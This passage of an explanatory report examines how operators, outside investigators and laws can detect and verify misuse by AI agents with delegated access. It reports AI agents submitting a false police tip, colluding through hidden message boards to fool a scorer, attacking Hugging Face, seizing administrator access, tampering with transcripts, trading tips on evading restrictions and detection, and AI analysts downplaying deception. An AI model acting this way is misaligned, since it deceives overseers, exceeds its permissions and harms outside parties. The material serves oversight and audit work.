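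Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the false police tip on 18 July. Anthropic had asked it to devise and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. Claude submitted a form saying that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Search Engine Journal reports that Claude's instructions barred it from logging in or sharing personal information but not from submitting forms, so a monitor that only checked for broken instructions could have missed the tip.

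Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), the police then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. This independent record had existed all along, but the police had no reason to look for it before Anthropic told them.

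| Case | First known action | Discovery | Notice to affected party | What raised the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's test | 25 July | 28 July | Before AISI published its report | Network traffic through Tor |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April | 24 July | 27 July | Transcript search after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | By 9 September | Transcripts gathered for METR |
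| Police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | Not known |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | Not known | 10 September | Not known |

AISI's one hour and Australia's 84 days, which Infosecurity Magazine contrasts, cover different periods. AISI's hour runs from the alert to containment, while the 84 days run from the access to the notice and may include time after OpenAI had discovered the problem. From the first known action to discovery, AISI took about three days, still far less than the 72 days for the police tip or the roughly seven months for the January incident.

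### Setting review rates, alert thresholds and retention periods

The examiner should usually review every entry in a small log. The forecasting agent ran 212 training jobs. If one of them was for another client, a random sample of 20 jobs would have only a 9 per cent chance of including it. The examiner would need to sample 202 jobs to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

For a large log, the principal can choose a sample size by deciding what rate of misuse would be unacceptable and dividing three by that rate. The sample should be larger if reviewers are likely to miss cases. The examiner should review every session involving payments, credentials or outside network access, plus a random sample of the rest to check for misuse in places nobody expected. If the examiner finds misuse in that sample, they should add similar sessions to the full review.

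An alert threshold depends on how many flags people can review and on whether the false-alarm rate applies to each session or to each action. If a monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of actions, independently of one another, it will raise at least one false alarm in 63 per cent of innocent sessions with 100 actions. The operator can require several flags before a person reviews a session, but a single flag should be enough to pause an action that is hard to undo, such as a large payment. For example, when Anthropic's newer monitor for tests detects an attempt to escape the test environment, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

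The threshold must also suit the work. Anthropic found that classifiers it already used in its public products would have blocked the first three incidents. It did not use them in cybersecurity tests, where they flag too much because a model following its instructions in a hacking exercise looks much like one misusing its access. An operator should therefore measure the false-alarm rate on innocent sessions from the same kind of work before choosing a threshold.

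Too many false alarms can also make reviewers careless. When 99 flags in 100 are false, a reviewer who dismisses them all is right 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings about faulty training environments as false positives, which kept those environments in use longer. A second reviewer could measure how often this happens by rechecking a random sample of dismissed flags, some of them planted.

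**Retention periods** should allow for incidents that are discovered late. If Anthropic had deleted transcripts after 30 days, it would have lost the transcripts of the January incident, the April runs and the police tip before anyone looked for them. Even six months, which Sharif's draft recommends for systems that are not high-risk, would have been too short for the January incident.

Keeping full transcripts for years would be expensive and would increase the harm from a leak. An operator could instead delete them after about a year and keep a compact index that lists the time, tool, account and outside address for each action. The first stage of a search like Anthropic's could run on such an index, but the second would need the full text. Keeping only the flagged sessions would save more space, but it would delete the records of any misuse the monitor had missed, so a better monitor could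 not find it later.

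## Outside investigators, affected parties and legal duties

When Anthropic searched its transcripts, it held the records, chose how to search them and decided what to publish. An operator in that position has customers and regulators to reassure, so a principal may want an outside investigator to examine the records. The businesses an agent dealt with may also have their own records. The law can require an operator to keep records or report incidents, though it seldom covers anything as ordinary as an unapproved purchase.

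### Six days at OpenAI

The most detailed outside investigation so far concerns the break-in at Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

OpenAI had been running a hacking test with agents that it meant to keep apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks impossible to complete as instructed, and they worked together on ways to fool the automated scorer. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

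OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from the last week of that period. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide what they did. OpenAI asked for the question of whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The investigators could not examine OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the incident, or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

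Some important events fell outside those limits. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents had been using an improvised message board since May, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to a cluster of the company's research computers. OpenAI also admits that one of its teams saw message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not know about it. The public has only the company's own account of that failure.

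#### Finding out what was missing

OpenAI first planned a single visit of two days. It invited the investigators back twice, and each visit changed what they could conclude:

| Visit | Transcripts available | Share of the relevant activity they held |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Unknown at the time |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | Roughly 30% |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% |

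OpenAI had compiled the first set by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how complete it was, Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages, traced a quarter of them, and estimated the true share at roughly 30 per cent after allowing for matches the search missed.

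For the last visit, OpenAI supplied every transcript from the test that mentioned the board's address in the relevant week. The investigators drew another 100 messages. They found the exact action behind 93 and the probable author of 6 more, leaving one unexplained. If 5 per cent of all the messages had come from agents not in those transcripts, a random sample of 100 would have included one or none of them only about 4 per cent of the time.

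This was a reconciliation that used the message board as the second record. It worked well but had two limits. An agent that joined the attack without using the board would appear in neither record. OpenAI also held both records, so the check was much better at exposing an accidental gap than a deliberate one. The investigators found no sign that OpenAI had removed anything from the transcripts, but they had no direct access to its systems and had to request each dataset.

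#### Falsified transcripts

The third visit also revealed that agents had tampered with the record of their tool calls in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 per cent. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small tests, easy to spot, and they saw no agent tamper with a transcript to hide a large piece of work. They could not rule this out, because successful tampering might leave no trace in the transcript. An earlier search for deception had missed all of the tampering, so a report based on the original two days would not have mentioned it.

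The agents' written reasoning suggested that they wanted to fool the scorer, not the people at OpenAI. An auditor should still worry, because some agents could change what the harness recorded, which made that part of the transcript a self-report.

Tampering aside, the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each run and no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated the times of actions from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, and OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions so they could test this method. Investigators would not need to make such estimates if operators logged the time of every action.

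#### AI analysts

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and three people could not read them in six days. Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators didn't notice either mistake for some time.

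The analysts also tended to side with the agent they were reading about. One attacker had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked a second analyst to review the write-up, and it replied that the first might have made the episode sound too worrying, since the other agents on the board had approved it.

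GPT-5.6 Sol was an especially awkward choice because about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were running the same model. The investigators say they cannot rule out that it lied to them. They also say they could not have completed the investigation in the time available without AI help, which seems right. An easy improvement would be to have a model from a different company reread a sample of the material.

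### The terms of access

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed only 30 word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators had to paraphrase the rest, and it withheld some figures as trade secrets. In return, the investigators could describe the general terms of the arrangement. They state at the top of their report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where they note it in the text.

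The outside investigators took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They could not query the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using that model too. Without access to it, nobody could rerun the episode with different instructions to see what would change.

Critics thought the team was too small and the range of dates and questions much too narrow. Some also objected to the word "independent". They argued that no other industry would use it for a review that the company being reviewed could redact, by people who needed that company's goodwill to be invited again. One suggestion was to give investigators powers like those of the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

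Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a harsh experience might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this affected their judgement calls while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They accepted the terms because they think early outside access is valuable and depends on good working relationships. They stand by their conclusions and credit OpenAI with answering questions freely and supplying more data than it first offered.

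The report is hard to dismiss as a whitewash, since a company that wanted one would hardly have publicised 700 agents attacking another business. The admission still helps a reader decide where to be sceptical. Pressure of this kind is more likely to have affected the report's tone and choice of questions than its counts of agents and messages.

### When reviewers see evidence that the public cannot

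A company's published account can omit evidence that would change a reader's mind. METR had a chance to compare the published and internal versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report when it reviewed part of the report. Anthropic had judged that there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the internal version for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

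Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of the safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

The withheld material most affected Jurkovic and colleagues' view of monitoring. Examples that appear only in the internal version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They could not publish the examples, but they could tell readers whether the examples had made their assessment more or less favorable. A principal could ask the same of any reviewer who signs a confidentiality agreement.

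Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, and did neither. The larger limitation is that the review relies entirely on a report that Anthropic wrote. It shows how a self-report looked to informed outsiders, but the reviewers could not check the underlying records.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a second review published in November, went further. Anthropic shared its private report and a good deal of other internal data for it. METR again agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could still redact material, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material.

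That right helps readers judge a redacted report, though it doesn't let them check it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He wrote that the company had "redacted a lot", which made METR's work harder for others to check, but that publishing the details could help other developers go faster.

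Anthropic has since offered more. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. It also wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, describes three levels of access:

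| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object in public |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

"Reviewed by an outside evaluator" could therefore mean different things, so readers need to know which level applied. Anthropic also chooses the evaluators.

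Even the third level excludes customer data, a sensible protection for customers that greatly limits what outside investigators can see of delegated access. If the operator in the forecasting example had built its agent on Claude, the conversations from the firm's 30 days would probably count as customer data. METR could then spend months inside Anthropic without seeing them. The firm would have to consent to a review and arrange it itself.

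Better access doesn't help much if nobody has stated what the reviewer should check. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity by one of the Hugging Face investigators, argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because the companies seldom make structured claims about risk that anyone could verify or refute. A claim about a purchasing card is much easier to put in a verifiable form than a claim about catastrophic risk, so a principal with a narrow question may get a firmer answer than METR could.

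### What affected parties can supply

An outside business that an agent has harmed or used holds records that the operator did not write. In the Hugging Face case, those records led to the first alarm. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI received the security alert that led it to investigate on 19 July, and took another day to connect the alert to the intrusion. Hugging Face had discovered the break-in on its own, but OpenAI established whose agents were responsible.

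#### The wiki incident

Outsiders can sometimes identify the operator too. In late August 2026, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd searched the internet for signs of unauthorised behaviour by AI agents and found DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone could edit. OpenAI had not disclosed that agents had been using the site since May to swap advice on how to complete their tasks, get around the company's restrictions and avoid detection.

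The wiki kept a history of its edits, and the researchers worked from that. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, which relays a Reuters investigation, gives the number of edits as more than 15,000. The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* (2026) puts the number of posts at more than 18,000. Several clues pointed to OpenAI:

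- About half of the usernames seemed to refer to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher".
- Much of the traffic came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses.
- Visitors from internet addresses associated with OpenAI had looked at the site, and the agents' posts fell off sharply after June.

None of these clues would be enough alone. Anyone can choose a username, and Azure has many customers. The visits were the best clue because an outsider posing as OpenAI would have struggled to fake them. The case became conclusive on 5 September, when OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own, a day after the researchers published.

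The edit history did not show why the agents behaved as they did. Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum* reports that the researchers had only what the agents wrote on the wiki. The researchers said the agents' private reasoning, which only OpenAI had, would probably reveal much more about their motives and strategy.

The outside records also do not establish when OpenAI learned of the incident. Reuters reported that officials learned of it some weeks before it became public and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face affair. The researchers think the company found out in June, when the visits took place. The visits are evidence that somebody connected with OpenAI opened the pages, but not that this person understood them or told anyone in charge. OpenAI denied a report that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

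In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that OpenAI kept the episode from METR and Redwood, and argues that companies should not be free to decide whether to disclose such events. OpenAI maintained that the wiki was unrelated to the Hugging Face break-in and would not have belonged in a report on it. The agents on the wiki do seem to have run on a different model, but they too used an unapproved message board, a few weeks earlier, and the investigators could not ask whether the July behaviour was part of a pattern. The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) reports the company's view that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

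An affected party can also destroy evidence without realising that it matters. In June, a DseWiki moderator began deleting the agents' pages, which is a normal way to deal with junk on a website. The agents made backup copies, and enough survived for the researchers to use. A business that finds strange activity on its systems should copy the logs before it cleans up, since they may be the only record that the operator didn't write.

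#### Why affected parties often fail to notice

Unlike the moderator, many victims don't notice that anything is wrong. CERT-In, the Indian government's computer emergency response team, reported in an advisory on unauthorised access by AI agents that none of the affected organisations had noticed the access themselves. A lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence that an agent behaved well.

Old logs become much more useful once someone knows what to search for. After OpenAI's disclosures, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, examined its own sites for similar activity. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) summarises the foundation's 5 October announcement that it had found unapproved edits, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, and heavy automated traffic that may have contributed to a partial outage in May. The foundation found no evidence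 that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

The foundation said only that it believes OpenAI ran the agents. Most affected parties will be similarly unsure who ran the agents they encountered. They can report what arrived, when, and from which account or address, but they usually cannot establish who instructed the agent, what its purpose was, or which other organisations it visited. That requires the operator's records, and the two sets of records are far more useful together than either is alone.

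The forecasting firm should therefore ask its sellers for every order in the period, which they can look up without having noticed anything unusual.

### What the law requires

A law can require someone to keep records, to tell the authorities or the public about an incident, or to let an independent party check. These duties are easy to confuse, but an operator might comply fully with a duty to keep logs without ever showing them to anyone.

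#### Logging under the EU's AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help with identifying risks and monitoring the system after its sale, and should let the organisation using it follow its operation. Other articles require suppliers and users to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Suppliers must also give the authorities access to these logs after a reasoned request.

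These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

The Act doesn't require anyone outside the supplier's control to write the log or hold a copy. So if the supplier is under suspicion, an Article 12 log is a self-reported record, though an authority can demand to see it. The Act does require suppliers to report serious incidents, such as deaths or serious damage to property. It also requires an outside assessment of some systems before they go on sale, but suppliers of most systems in the listed areas assess themselves.

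Many agents will also fall outside these rules because they are not high-risk. An agent that buys weather data and trains a forecasting model probably isn't high-risk, although one that controls part of the electricity grid might be.

Technical standards add detail to the law's general requirements. ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging in AI systems, and prEN 18229-1, a European standard in preparation, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. These standards are voluntary, but under the AI Act, a supplier that follows a standard the EU has formally recognised for the purpose is presumed to comply with the matching requirement. This presumption applies to the design of the logging system and doesn't establish that any particular log entry is true.

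#### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful AI models. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks. All developers covered by the law must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers. Members of the public, including affected parties, can report incidents to the same office without waiting for the developer to do so.

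The definition of an incident is narrow and mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test meant to provoke it. Neither an agent buying $350 of satellite images without approval nor an operator using a client's GPUs for someone else comes close to meeting this definition.

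New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but gives them only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Fines can reach a million dollars for a first violation. In both states the deadline depends on the developer recognising that it has an incident to report, which it may not do if it hasn't searched its transcripts.

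Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028 and should make it harder for a developer to publish a framework and ignore it, but auditing a company once a year is different from examining a particular customer's run.

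| Rule | Must someone log the agent's actions? | Must someone disclose incidents? | Must an independent party check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, serious ones, to the authorities | Only for some systems, before sale |
| ISO and European logging standards | Only if the supplier adopts them | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | No | Yes, critical ones, normally within 15 days | No |
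| New York's RAISE Act | No | Yes, critical ones, within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No | Yes, under rules similar to the other two states' | Yes, every year from 2028 |

The American laws apply to the companies that develop frontier models. The operator in the forecasting example builds its agent on someone else's model and is probably far too small to be covered. So a principal that wants logs, prompt notice and an outside review for ordinary delegated access will usually have to require them in the contract.

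### A test of independence

The cases above suggest five questions to ask about anyone who claims to have investigated an operator independently.

1. **Who chose the scope?** OpenAI's dates left out the message boards of May and the attack on its own computers.
2. **Who holds the raw data?** The first transcripts that OpenAI selected held less than a third of the relevant activity, and the investigators needed a second source to discover that.
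3. **Who decides what the investigator can publish?** Redactions are easier to accept if the investigator can disclose that they exist and whether they affect the findings.
4. **Who pays, and what else does the investigator stand to lose?** METR took no fee from OpenAI, but it depends on companies for access to future incidents.
5. **Is there a second source of records that the operator doesn't control?** This could be a seller, a cloud provider, a victim or a public website.

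| Investigation | Scope | Raw data | Publication | Money and dependence | Second source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Dates set by OpenAI, questions agreed | OpenAI | OpenAI could redact | No fee, but free model use and a need for future access | Message board, also held by OpenAI |
| METR's October review of Anthropic | One section of Anthropic's report | Anthropic | Anthropic could veto or redact, but did neither | A need for future access | None |
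| DseWiki researchers | Researchers | The wiki | Researchers | No known dependence on OpenAI | The wiki's own history |
| Wikimedia's search | Wikimedia | Wikimedia | Wikimedia | No known dependence on OpenAI | Wikimedia's own records |

The last two investigations do far better on the test, but they revealed much less about why the agents acted as they did. As long as access is voluntary, more independent investigators tend to get less of it, because a company can refuse to admit an investigator whose terms it dislikes. An investigation that does poorly on the test may still be the best available evidence about an agent's reasoning.

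Whether the operator pays an investigator probably matters less than people think. Companies pay their financial auditors, and readers still find the audits useful, partly because auditors follow professional rules and someone inspects their work. A fixed fee agreed in advance may harm an investigator's independence less than unpaid access that the operator can withdraw after an unwelcome finding.

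The fifth question matters most for a claim that no misuse took place, because Zhao and colleagues' proof also applies to outside investigators. Investigators who have only the operator's logs can't rule out misuse that was never logged, even with complete freedom to investigate and publish.

A principal has the most bargaining power before the work starts. The forecasting firm could reserve the right to appoint its own reviewer, who may examine any date and report everything to the firm, even if the operator can redact a public version. The contract could require the operator to preserve its transcripts as soon as anyone raises a concern, and to authorise its model provider to release a list of all the calls made for the project. Because the firm rents the GPUs and holds the card, it doesn't need the operator's permission to ask the cloud provider and the card issuer to send their records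 straight to the reviewer.
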